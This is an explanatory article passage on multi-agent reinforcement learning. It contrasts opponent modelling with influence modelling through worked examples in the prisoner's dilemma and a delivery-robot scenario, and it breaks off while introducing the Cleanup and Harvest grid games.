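# Modelling influence between learning agents, and how it differs from modelling their strategies

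## Several learners in one environment, and two ways to model them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent here is any program or robot that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and receives a numerical reward. It learns by changing how it chooses actions so that it receives more reward. Each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do, so an agent often benefits from modelling them. Researchers build such models in two ways. In opponent modelling, an agent infers another agent's strategy in order to predict its actions and respond to them. In influence modelling, an agent measures how its own behaviour affects another agent.

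Suppose two delivery robots reach a narrow door from opposite sides, and each can go or wait. If both go, they jam, and if both wait, no parcel arrives. Each robot does best by going when the other waits and waiting when the other goes. This is a strategic interaction, a situation in which each agent's best choice depends on what the others choose. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* uses the term only when people are aware of these mutual effects. It uses the wider term "social interaction" whenever people's actions affect each other's outcomes, as when one household's heating adds to everyone's climate change. Designers of learning agents choose whether to build in that awareness, so a robot can repeatedly block another without anything in its program representing that it does.

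### Markov games

The usual mathematical setting for a single learner is the Markov decision process, in which one agent acts on an environment whose rules do not change. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, called this a "solipsistic view", because any second agent can only be part of the scenery, with fixed behaviour. Littman proposed that the field take over a model from game theory instead, the Markov game or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley had introduced in 1953. It has these parts:

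- a set of agents, numbered 1 to $n$;
- a set of states $s$ (at the door, where each robot stands);
- a set of actions for each agent, where one action $a_i$ from every agent $i$ makes up a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$;
- a transition function $T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ after joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$;
- a reward function $R_i(s, \mathbf{a})$ for each agent;
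- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Both the transitions and the rewards depend on the joint action, so no agent controls either alone. With $n = 1$, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out, the definition reduces to a Markov decision process. With a single state, it becomes one matrix game played repeatedly. The framework is still widely used, including for language models that play social games with each other, as in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025).

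A policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ in state $s$. "Strategy" means the same, and is the more common word when the other agents' choices matter. A policy may also depend on the history of play. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that agents need history even when they can see the whole state, because past moves are their evidence about the others' policies.

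An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over time, with the reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The value function is the return agent $i$ can expect from state $s$ when all the agents follow their policies, written together as $\pi$:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R_i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big)$$

The action-value function is the expected return when the agents first take a particular joint action and only then go back to their policies:

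$$Q_i^{\pi}(s, \mathbf{a}) = R_i(s, \mathbf{a}) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})\, V_i^{\pi}(s')$$

Agent $i$ picks only its own part of $\mathbf{a}$. Averaging $Q_i^{\pi}(s, \mathbf{a})$ over what the others are likely to do gives $Q_i^{\pi}(s, a_i)$, the worth of its own action. The advantage is how much better that action is than the agent's usual behaviour in the same state:

$$\mathrm{Adv}_i^{\pi}(s, a_i) = Q_i^{\pi}(s, a_i) - V_i^{\pi}(s)$$

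### The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat

The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest game that shows most of the difficulties. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below, which list the first agent's reward first, come from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017).

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
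|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| First defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting earns an agent 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other does, and lowers the other agent's reward by 2. So in a single round both defect and get −2, though both would get −1 if they cooperated. Suppose each agent tosses a fair coin to decide. Cooperating then has an expected reward of −2 and defecting has −1, so the value of the coin-toss policy is −1.5 and the advantage of defecting is +0.5.

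When a game is repeated, an agent can react to what the other did before. If agents remember one round, the repeated game is a Markov game whose state is the last joint action. A policy then needs only five numbers, the probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Tit-for-tat is the policy that cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last move. Two tit-for-tat players earn −1 each per round, and two constant defectors earn −2 each. Both pairs can be Nash equilibria, meaning that neither agent gains by changing its policy alone. Foerster and colleagues note that, by the folk theorem, the infinitely repeated game has infinitely many equilibria.

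Whether defecting against tit-for-tat is worthwhile depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. Steady cooperation earns a total of $-1/(1-\gamma)$. Steady defection earns 0 once and −2 in every later round, for a total of $-2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so cooperation is better when $\gamma$ is above one half. At $\gamma = 0.96$, the value used in Foerster and colleagues' experiments on this game, the totals are −25 and −48. A single defection also lowers the total. It earns 0 instead of −1, but tit-for-tat defects in the next round, and the best way to restore cooperation is to cooperate in that round for a reward of −3. The expected return from that round onward is $-3 + 0.96 \times (-25) = -27$, so the return from the single defection is $0 + 0.96 \times (-27) = -25.92$. Its advantage over continued cooperation is therefore −0.92, even though it raises the immediate reward by 1.

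Tit-for-tat is famous because it won two computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod organised from 1979 on, despite being a very simple program. It may be more famous than the evidence justifies. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) used the scores from the first tournament to replay it as preliminary groups followed by a final, for all 756,756 ways of dividing the 15 programs into three groups of five. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these tournaments, and another program won 30%. Tit-for-tat can also never outscore the opponent it is facing. It is still useful for studying influence, because it is about the simplest policy whose next move depends entirely on what the other agent just did.

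### Why the environment will not hold still

Suppose every other agent keeps to a fixed policy. Then agent $i$ can fold them into the environment by averaging over their actions (written $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$, the joint action without agent $i$'s part):

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(\mathbf{a}_{-i} \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i})$$

The rewards can be averaged in the same way. Garrido-Merchán shows that the result is exactly a Markov decision process, and that its optimal policy is a best response, the policy that earns the agent the most reward against those particular agents. The tit-for-tat calculations above were an example. Because the opponent was fixed, they needed only two states, "it will cooperate next" and "it will defect next".

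The reduction fails once the others learn too. Their policies $\pi_{-i}$ sit inside the formula, so each time they update, agent $i$ faces new transition probabilities and new expected rewards. This is non-stationarity. Lin and colleagues write it as an inequality between two successive updates, $k$ and $k+1$, of the other agents:

$$J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^{k}) \neq J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^{k+1})$$

where $J_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return. In the one-round dilemma, a defector facing an agent that cooperates half the time expects −1. If the other learns to cooperate only one time in ten, the defector expects −1.8, having changed nothing. The usual proofs that single-agent algorithms converge assume a stationary environment and no longer apply. The algorithms still run, of course, and many people use them anyway. An agent that improves its own reward step by step and treats the others as fixed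 is a naive learner.

Littman's experiments show how much a policy's success can depend on its opponent. In a two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid, Littman trained a policy for a million steps against an opponent that moved at random, using Q-learning, a standard single-agent algorithm that estimates action values from experience. The policy won 99.4% of its completed games against a random opponent and 26.1% against a simple hand-written player. Littman then froze the policy and trained a challenger to beat it, and the policy won none of 5,500 games. Much of that last failure came from Q-learning choosing a single action in each state, which a prepared defender can always block in this game. But the policy was the same in all three tests, so its score means little unless the opponent is specified.

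### Measuring how far two distributions differ

Policies are probability distributions over actions, so both kinds of modelling need a way to say how different two distributions are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of a distribution $P$ from a distribution $Q$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is the average, over outcomes drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability under $P$ to its probability under $Q$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats.

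The KL divergence of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time from a fair coin is $0.9 \log_2 (0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \log_2 (0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.53 bits. The divergence of the fair coin from the biased one is about 0.74 bits. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For variables $X$ and $Y$ it is

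$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = \sum_x p(x)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x) \,\|\, p(y)\big)$$

The right-hand form is more useful here because it compares the distribution of $Y$ given a known $x$ with the overall distribution of $Y$, and averages the divergence over $x$. If we put the biased coin in a bag with a second one that lands tails 90% of the time, then draw one blindly and toss it, heads and tails are equally likely. Once we know which coin it is, the odds become 90–10 in favour of the side it is biased towards, so the mutual information between coin and toss is again 0.53 bits. It would be zero with two fair coins, and one bit if one coin always landed heads and the other always landed tails.

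### The two questions

Now let $X$ be robot A's move at the door and $Y$ be robot B's. Suppose that B can see A's move before choosing its own. B goes with probability 0.8 when A stops short of the door and with probability 0.3 when A edges forward.

In opponent modelling, A tries to predict what B will do. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model of another agent as a function from some part of the observed history to a prediction about that agent, such as its next action, its goal, its beliefs or the type of player it is. The word "opponent" comes from early work on competitive games such as chess, but the modelled agent may also be a partner. If A has stopped at this door many times and B has usually gone through, A can predict that B will go through again, so A can wait.

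In influence modelling, A asks what would change for B if A acted differently. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) phrase this as a question an agent asks about a move it has already made: "How would j's action change if I had acted differently in this situation?" To answer, A needs a counterfactual action, one it did not take. If A stopped, it compares B's action probability of 0.8 with the 0.3 that would have followed from edging forward. If A does each half the time, the mutual information between its move and B's is about 0.19 bits. Such a number is an influence measure, describing outgoing influence for A and incoming influence for B. Some researchers give agents extra training reward, called an influence reward, for having this influence.

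"What would change for B" can refer to B's actions, the states it passes through, or its expected reward, and a change in one need not come with a change in the others. The drop from 0.8 to 0.3 is action influence, a change in the probabilities of B's actions. If B instead drives forward whatever A does, A has no influence on B's actions but still influences its states, because B stands still when A is in the doorway and rolls through when A is out of the way. Return influence is the effect on B's expected reward. It may be large if B's parcel is urgent, or zero if a second door just as near lets B arrive on time by another route.

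The remaining version works over a longer period, through B's learning. If A pushes through at every meeting, B may slowly learn to wait whenever A comes into view. Choosing a policy to produce this kind of effect is opponent shaping.

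## Inferring another agent's strategy and responding to it

Opponent modelling usually has two steps. An agent turns what it has observed into an estimate of the other agents' policies, then computes a best response to that estimate. Lin and colleagues write the steps as

$$\hat{\pi}_{-i} = m(h_t), \qquad a_i \sim \pi_i^{\mathrm{br}}(\,\cdot \mid \hat{\pi}_{-i}, h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the history of play up to time $t$, $m$ is the modelling function, $\hat{\pi}_{-i}$ is the estimate and $\pi_i^{\mathrm{br}}$ is the response policy. Caen et al. (2026), in *StratFormer*, note that research on games has mostly treated estimating and responding as separate problems. The separation lets people inspect the model and reuse it with different planners. It also means that errors in the estimate pass straight into the response, and a best response to a wrong estimate can earn less than ignoring the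 other agent would have.

Albrecht and Stone sort the methods into seven families.

| Method | What the model predicts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Policy reconstruction | Action probabilities, from a model fitted to past actions | May need many observations |
| Type-based reasoning | Action probabilities, from a belief over known candidate policies | Predicts badly if no candidate is close to the truth |
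| Classification | A label such as "aggressive", or a number | Hard to update during play |
| Plan recognition | The agent's goal and likely next steps | Often needs a hand-written library of plans |
| Recursive reasoning | The next action, from a simulation of the agent's own reasoning | Expensive, and assumes a rational agent |
| Graphical models | Action probabilities, from a diagram of what each decision depends on | Scales badly to long sequences of decisions |
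| Group modelling | Joint actions, goals or plans of a team | Members depend on each other in complex ways |

Agents can also model others implicitly. A policy network with memory may learn regularities in a partner's behaviour because doing so helps it earn reward, even if it has no built-in predictor.

### Reconstructing a policy from observed actions

The oldest method is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player counts how often the other has taken each action, $N_j(a)$, and treats the frequencies as the other's policy:

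$$\hat{\pi}_j(a) = \frac{N_j(a)}{\sum_{a'} N_j(a')}$$

A single set of action frequencies cannot represent a policy that responds to what happens in the game. Suppose A alternates between cooperating and defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and its partner plays tit-for-tat. The partner cooperates in about half the rounds, so A models it as choosing at random with equal probability. The best response to such a partner is to defect every time, but against tit-for-tat this soon earns −2 a round. If A instead keeps separate counts for rounds after it cooperated and rounds after it defected, it finds that the partner always cooperates in the first case and never in the second. The best response is then to cooperate, which earns −1 a round, unless A heavily discounts later rewards. These two counts come close to an influence measure, because the difference between them shows how the partner's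 behaviour varies with A's previous move.

Choosing what to condition on is often hard. Predictions are unreliable if the model uses too little of the history, and the agent learns slowly if it uses too much. Two agents with two actions each have four joint outcomes per round, so a model that conditions on the last five rounds needs $4^5 = 1{,}024$ separate distributions. One method that Albrecht and Stone describe keeps frequencies for many subsets of the recent history and uses whichever subset gives the least uncertain prediction. Other methods replace the frequencies with a more compact model, such as a decision tree, a finite automaton or a neural network. Jaques and colleagues' influence-rewarded agents also contain a network of this kind, but they use it to calculate influence.

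Hidden information makes it difficult to estimate an opponent's strategy even by counting its actions. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) explains that when players can see everything, the observed action frequencies approach a fixed opponent's true policy by the law of large numbers. In poker, the opponent's cards are private, so an observer often cannot tell which decision point a bet came from, and therefore which count to update. According to the same paper, existing methods fail to accurately model even opponents that never change, in small two-player games. Some poker programs reduce the problem by starting from a Nash equilibrium policy and gradually shifting it towards the observed play, so they have a sensible model before the data arrive.

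### Choosing among known types

Reconstruction from scratch is slow. If an agent already has a list of candidate policies, or types, it only needs to find out which one it is facing. It starts with a belief $b_0(\pi^k)$, the probability of each type $\pi^k$, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observed action $a_j$:

$$b_{t+1}(\pi^k) = \frac{\pi^k(a_j \mid s)\; b_t(\pi^k)}{\sum_{l} \pi^l(a_j \mid s)\; b_t(\pi^l)}$$

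Take the two delivery robots again, and let A consider two types for B. The reactive type behaves as B did before, going with probability 0.8 when A stops and 0.3 when A edges forward. The stubborn type goes with probability 0.9 whatever A does. A starts at even odds. At the first meeting A stops and B goes, so the probability that B is reactive becomes

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5} \approx 0.47$$

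At the second meeting, A edges forward and B waits. A reactive B would wait then with probability 0.7 and a stubborn B with probability 0.1, so the belief that B is reactive rises to $0.7 \times 0.47 / (0.7 \times 0.47 + 0.1 \times 0.53) \approx 0.86$.

Suppose that A earns 1 for getting through, −1 for a jam and 0 for stopping. Edging forward has an expected reward of 0.4 against the reactive type and −0.8 against the stubborn one, so it beats stopping only when A believes B is reactive with probability above two thirds. An agent that maximised its immediate reward would therefore have stopped at both meetings. It would also have learned very little, because the two types behave almost alike when A stops. If B is reactive, a meeting gives on average about 1.5 bits of evidence for the right type when A edges forward, but only 0.06 when A stops.

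So A may want to experiment. At even odds, edging forward once has an expected reward of −0.2. But B waits with probability 0.4, which raises A's belief to 0.875 and the expected reward of edging forward to 0.25 at each later meeting. The experiment therefore gains an average of 0.1 per later meeting, which makes up for the initial expected loss after two. Albrecht and Stone warn that such experiments can change the modelled agent's behaviour in unintended ways, and they list safe exploration as one of the field's nine open problems. The calculation above leaves out this risk. If B learns from A's edging forward, its type may no longer be the one A just inferred.

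A second weakness is that Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other. If B tosses a fair coin, A becomes almost certain that B is reactive, because that type fits B's behaviour less badly than the other. A then expects an average of 0.4 per meeting from edging forward but gets 0. A statistical test can detect the mistake, because in 100 meetings where A edges forward, B goes about 50 times, while the reactive type would go about 30 times. A can then reject its model and switch to a minimax policy, the one with the best worst case, but the test does not show how to repair the model.

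*Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) tested 13 planners, most of them built around such beliefs, in grids where each agent has to reach a goal without collisions. The planner was not given the other agents' goals, so for each agent it considered one possible type per empty cell. Each type is a policy that heads for its cell by the shortest path, with some random moves. The figures below are average path lengths for some of the planners, with a collision counted as the maximum length allowed (48 steps with four agents, 256 with fifty). The first figure in each pair is for mostly goal-directed opponents, and the second is for malicious ones that sometimes chase the planner.

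| Planner | 4 agents | 50 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, ignoring the others | 13.4 / 20.9 | 182.0 / 193.7 |
| Safe agent | 13.5 / 11.4 | 111.8 / 79.4 |
| Enhanced safe agent | 8.4 / 11.8 | 74.6 / 79.8 |
| Full tree search with updated beliefs | 8.3 / 13.7 | too expensive |
| Sampled tree search with updated beliefs | 11.7 / 18.5 | 119.3 / 132.9 |

The safe agent rules out every move that could lead to a collision, whatever the others do, and takes the best of the rest, so it doesn't need to predict their behaviour. The enhanced version also assumes that a neighbour which has stood still for long enough is probably there for good, and walks around it. Careful planning over beliefs does slightly better than these simple rules when there are few agents and the types are well chosen. The simple rules do better against malicious opponents, because the types are wrong, and with fifty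 agents, because the search cannot go deep enough. Results varied a great deal between runs, especially with fifty agents, but the gaps with fifty agents are large.

Zhu and Lin also tested two versions of one planner with two agents on a small grid. The first version kept its initial belief, while the second updated its belief and replanned at every step. Updating cut the average path from 6.6 to 4.8 steps against goal-directed opponents, and from 9.4 to 5.0 when both agents ran the same planner. It made almost no difference against malicious opponents (5.00 and 4.96).

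### Learned embeddings

Both approaches so far need to see what the other agent does. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that needs this only during training. They call it Local Information Agent Modelling, or LIAM. A recurrent network, the encoder, reads the agent's own observations and past actions and compresses them into a short list of numbers $z_t$, called an embedding. A second network, the decoder, tries to reconstruct from $z_t$ what the other agent is observing, $o_t^{-1}$, and doing, $a_t^{-1}$. Training reduces the loss

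$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{t=1}^{H} \Big( \big(f^{o}(z_t) - o_t^{-1}\big)^2 - \log f^{\pi}(a_t^{-1} \mid z_t) \Big)$$

where $H$ is the episode length and $f^{o}$ and $f^{\pi}$ are the two outputs of the decoder. The agent's policy takes $z_t$ as an extra input, and the agent learns it by ordinary reinforcement learning at the same time. After training the decoder is no longer necessary, so the agent acts on its own observations alone.

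Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM on a communication task, a foraging task and a predator–prey game, each with ten fixed policies for the other agents and five training runs. They compared it with an agent that could see the others' observations and actions throughout, and an agent with memory but no explicit model of the others. In all three environments, LIAM's returns were closer to those of the fully informed agent.

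The communication task shows how the embedding works. Each of two agents must walk to the landmark of its own colour, but only the other agent can see that colour. In one episode the controlled agent was red, but by step 7 it had wrongly settled on blue and was walking to the blue landmark. It kept sending different messages and observing the reactions, and after about ten steps it turned towards the red landmark. When Papoudakis and colleagues removed the agent's own actions from the encoder's input, returns fell significantly. The agent was learning about its partner partly from how the partner responded to it, so this strategy model depends on the agent's influence on its partner. LIAM also needs the partner to influence the agent. If the partner's actions never affect what the controlled agent observes, the embedding can only describe an average over the possible partners.

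LIAM predicts the other agent's current observation and action, while other methods predict future states. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) asked whether any single prediction target works in every environment. They trained four encoders, one each for predicting the opponent's actions, the opponent's observations, future states and the agent's own future rewards, and let the agent learn how to weight them. In simplified poker, predator–prey, foraging and a football scenario with six opponents, they compared this mixture with LIAM, two other modelling methods and an agent with no opponent model.

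The mixture was usually the best method or close to it. LIAM matched it in poker, where a hand lasts two or three steps, but did worse in environments with more complex rewards. The method that predicts future states did well in foraging but scored below the agent with no opponent model in one predator–prey setting. Each of the four encoders, used alone, performed poorly in at least one environment. The encoder for the agent's own future rewards carried the most weight in two of the four environments, although it represents how the opponent's behaviour will affect the agent's reward and does not predict the behaviour itself. All the methods scored lower against opponents they had not met in training.

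### Recursive reasoning

If B is also modelling A, A can predict B by simulating B's reasoning, which includes B's prediction of A, and so on. Programs stop this regress at a fixed depth by assuming a simple behaviour at the bottom, such as random play. They work out the best response to that behaviour, then the best response to that response, until they reach A's actual decision.

Reasoning more deeply helps only if the other agent stops exactly one level lower. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose that a level-zero agent, which has no model of the other, favours rock. A level-one agent then plays paper, a level-two agent plays scissors, and a level-three agent plays rock again, which beats the level-two agent but loses to the level-one agent. Each agent that models the other also assumes that it reasons more deeply than the other, which cannot be true of both.

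The number of decision problems grows quickly when A is unsure what B is like. If A considers five possible models of B, and each contains five possible models of A, there are 5 decision problems at the first level, 25 at the second and 125 at the third. In the most general framework, each is a full planning problem under uncertainty. Deep reasoning seems unnecessary, though. Albrecht and Stone cite a model of human play in which people reason 1.5 levels deep on average, and experiments with artificial agents in rock-paper-scissors and negotiation in which going deeper than two levels brought no significant benefit. Lin and colleagues avoid the inference by letting agents read each other's policies as source code, with a language model writing the best response, but this works only if the agents' code is available to each other.

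### When opponent modelling pays off

Most papers on opponent modelling report that a new method beats a baseline, with less attention to when the other agent is worth modelling. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027), a study from October 2026, addresses that question. Two agents competed for food on an 11-by-11 grid, where each could see only 2 cells around it (thick fog) or 5 (thin fog). The learner's opponent model was a network that used recent observations to map where the opponent was probably heading. Its training labels came from the log of each completed training episode, which recorded the food the opponent actually reached. A standard deep Q-learning agent received this map as an extra input, and an otherwise identical agent did not.

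Both learners trained against an opponent that heads for the nearest food it thinks it can get first. On a sparse map with seven pieces of food, where equal players would get 3.5 each, the learner with the model collected 0.64 more pieces per game than the plain learner in thick fog and 0.41 more in thin fog. Against a forager it had not met in training, the gains were 0.31 and 0.52, though the variation between runs was as large as the 0.31 gain itself. On a map with plenty of food close together, the gain was at most 0.23 wherever the plain learner trained successfully, because losing one piece matters little when another is nearby.

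The gain also nearly vanished, to 0.12 and 0.02, against an opponent that sees the whole map and races to take the food nearest the learner. Petran and Edelkamp explain that a forager's movements reveal its goal, which is a fact about the environment, whereas this opponent's goal is the learner itself. The learner already knows where it is, so predicting the opponent's target adds little. The learner might instead benefit from knowing how its own movements steer the opponent, which is a question about influence.

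These figures come from learners that used three steps of real reward before relying on their own value estimates. With one step, training is less stable. On the sparse map, one plain learner collapsed in thick fog, and all three runs in thin fog ended at 37–46% of an equal share. No learner with an opponent model collapsed. Petran and Edelkamp blanked out the map after training to find out where the benefit came from. In the three-step runs, this removed the entire advantage in five of six conditions. Against the training opponent in thick fog, it turned a lead of 0.64 into a deficit of 0.47. In the one-step runs, a clear lead remained, so the model had mainly helped the agent to train in those runs.

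Some of the benefit may come from having any kind of memory, rather than from modelling the opponent, because the map summarises a history of observations that the plain learner never sees. When both learners also received a running map of estimated food and opponent positions, the advantage in thin fog fell from 0.96 to 0.04, partly because the agent with the opponent model got worse. In thick fog it fell only from 0.90 to 0.60. Two other reasons for caution are that each condition had three training runs, and that blanking an input a network has learned to expect can harm its performance beyond the effect of the lost information.

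### When the other agent adapts

Almost all of these results involve opponents that do not learn. Papoudakis and colleagues used opponents with fixed policies, as did Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues, and Petran and Edelkamp used opponents that followed hand-written rules. Zhu and Lin assume that opponents neither use history nor learn, which they describe as a strong assumption. Some methods allow opponents to change slowly or to switch occasionally between fixed policies. Albrecht and Stone list changing behaviour as an open problem because there is essentially no limit on what another agent may do next.

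When the other agent changes its strategy, an estimate from past data lags behind. Suppose a partner cooperates half the time for 100 rounds and then only one time in ten. After another 100 rounds, its overall frequency of cooperation is still about 30%. An agent can forget faster by reducing the weight of every past observation by 10% each round, which brings the estimate down to about 15% within 20 rounds. But the estimate then rests on the equivalent of only 19 observations. If the partner chooses by tossing a coin, the estimate's standard error is about 11 percentage points, compared with 5 for a plain count over 100 rounds.

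The lag is worse when the agent's own response causes the change. As *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) points out, a player can find out whether a strategy works only by using it, and each use shows the opponent what the strategy does. Past wins can then overstate the chance of winning the next game. For example, between sessions of a 120,000-hand match, the poker program Libratus computed new responses to the bet sizes its human opponents had used most. A model of Libratus from the first session would have been out of date by the second, especially about those bets.

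An agent can handle an opponent whose strategy changes by continually re-estimating that strategy and discarding old data when they stop being useful. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) proposes an algorithm that repeatedly restarts its learner with different settings and does not need to know in advance how often the opponent will switch policy. This suits an opponent that switches occasionally better than one that changes after every game. The agent can also exploit its model less aggressively. "Safe" best responses have a setting between 0 and 1 that moves the agent from fully exploiting its model towards a policy that is hard to exploit. This reduces the harm from an outdated model, but the agent gives up some reward when the model is right.

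The third reply is to predict the change. *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (2021), or MBOM, starts from the observation that an agent with a lagging model struggles to keep up with an opponent that learns. An MBOM agent has a model of the environment in which it can simulate play. It begins with an estimate of the opponent's current policy, then simulates how the opponent would improve against the agent's own policy, and repeats the step to get a series of imagined opponents $\hat{\pi}_j^{(0)}, \hat{\pi}_j^{(1)}, \dots$, each a further round of reasoning ahead. Its working model is a mixture of them,

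$$\hat{\pi}_j = \sum_m \alpha_m\, \hat{\pi}_j^{(m)}$$

with larger weights $\alpha_m$ on the imagined policies that most resemble the opponent's real behaviour. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent whose opponent has favoured rock will play paper, and can imagine the opponent discovering this and moving to scissors. When a few scissors appear, the weight shifts to a policy that the agent has already prepared, well before a frequency count would have caught up.

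MBOM combines recursive reasoning with something close to type-based reasoning, except that the agent generates the types itself. It requires a usable model of the environment and should help most when the opponent improves in roughly the way the agent imagined. Because the imagined opponents improve against the agent's own policy, MBOM forecasts how the agent's behaviour will change the opponent's. The agent uses this forecast to respond in time, whereas an opponent-shaping agent would use it to choose which change to cause.

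## Influence on another agent's actions

Jaques and colleagues used action influence as a training reward. An agent earns this social influence reward when its action changes what the other agents are about to do. The researchers expected the reward to improve coordination. They also wanted a method that didn't require agents to see each other's rewards, as several earlier methods had.

### Calculating the reward

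Suppose that agent $k$ acts first, and agent $j$ sees $k$'s action before choosing its own. The calculation has four steps.

1. Take $j$'s action probabilities given what $k$ actually did, $\pi_j(a_j \mid a_k, s)$.
2. Replace $k$'s action with a counterfactual action $\tilde{a}_k$, keep everything else the same, and compute $j$'s action probabilities again.
3. Average $j$'s probabilities over all of $k$'s possible actions, weighting each action by how likely $k$ was to take it. The result is $j$'s marginal policy:

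$$\bar{\pi}_j(a_j \mid s) = \sum_{\tilde{a}_k} \pi_k(\tilde{a}_k \mid s)\, \pi_j(a_j \mid \tilde{a}_k, s)$$

4. Measure the KL divergence of $j$'s actual response from its marginal policy, and add up the divergences for all the other agents:

$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_j(\,\cdot \mid a_k, s) \,\|\, \bar{\pi}_j(\,\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

The marginal policy is the best description of $j$'s behaviour for an observer who doesn't know what $k$ did. If $j$ ignores $k$, $j$'s actual response matches the marginal policy and the influence is zero. The comparison keeps everything else the same, including $j$'s memory, because otherwise the effect of earlier events could be mistaken for the effect of $k$'s action.

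Agent $k$ then learns from a weighted sum of its ordinary reward from the environment, $e_k$, and its influence:

$$r_k = \alpha e_k + \beta c_k$$

The expected value of $c_k$ is the mutual information between the two agents' actions. Since $k$ draws its action from its own policy, its expected influence on a single agent $j$ is

$$\sum_{a_k} \pi_k(a_k \mid s)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_j(\,\cdot \mid a_k, s) \,\|\, \bar{\pi}_j(\,\cdot \mid s)\big) = I(a_k; a_j \mid s)$$

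This is the second form of the mutual information formula given earlier, with $k$'s action as the known variable and $j$'s marginal policy as the overall distribution.

Mutual information gives one number for the whole situation, and it is the same in both directions. The KL divergence in step 4 measures $k$'s influence on $j$ and scores each of $k$'s actions separately. Jaques and colleagues preferred it as a reward because an agent should learn more easily when it can tell which of its actions had the effect.

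### How an agent's own habits change its score

Suppose agent $k$ can play L or R, and agent $j$ goes left with probability 0.9 after L and 0.1 after R. The table gives $k$'s influence in bits for two ways of playing.

| How often $k$ plays L | $j$'s marginal probability of left | Score for L | Score for R | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 99% | 0.892 | 0.0005 | 2.44 | 0.025 |

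Agent $j$ follows the same rule in both rows, so an opponent model of $j$ would contain the same two probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1. The mutual information still falls by a factor of about 20, because $k$ rarely does anything that would make $j$ change direction. A low influence score can therefore mean that $j$ ignores $k$, or that $k$ almost always behaves the same way.

When $k$ usually plays L, playing R once earns it 2.44 bits, so the influence reward pushes $k$ to play R more often until it plays the two equally often. This can reduce its task reward. Suppose that $k$ receives an environment reward of 1 for L and 0 for R, with $\alpha = 1$. If the influence weight $\beta$ is below about 0.39 per bit, $k$ does best by always playing L. At $\beta = 1$, its best policy plays L about 75% of the time, so it gives up a quarter of its task reward for 0.41 bits of influence.

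The scores also leave out the direction of the effect. If $j$ went right after L and left after R, with the same probabilities, every influence score in the table would be unchanged. An agent that has to avoid colliding with $j$ needs to know which way $j$ will go, so it needs a model of $j$'s strategy.

Jaques and colleagues tried two other ways of comparing the distributions. Pointwise mutual information uses only the action $j$ took. After a rare R, it is about 3.06 bits if $j$ goes right and −3.16 bits if $j$ goes left, which averages to 2.44. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the midpoint between them. It is at most 1 bit, and is 0.52 for the rare R. Jaques and colleagues found that the choice of measure made little difference to their results, although in this example it changes the reward for a rare action almost fivefold.

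### Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two grid games with five agents each. Both games are sequential social dilemmas, which resemble the prisoner's dilemma except that agents cooperate through their behaviour over many steps rather than through a single choice. An agent gains 1 point for each apple it collects. It can also fire a fining beam, which loses it 1 point and takes 50 from any agent the beam hits.

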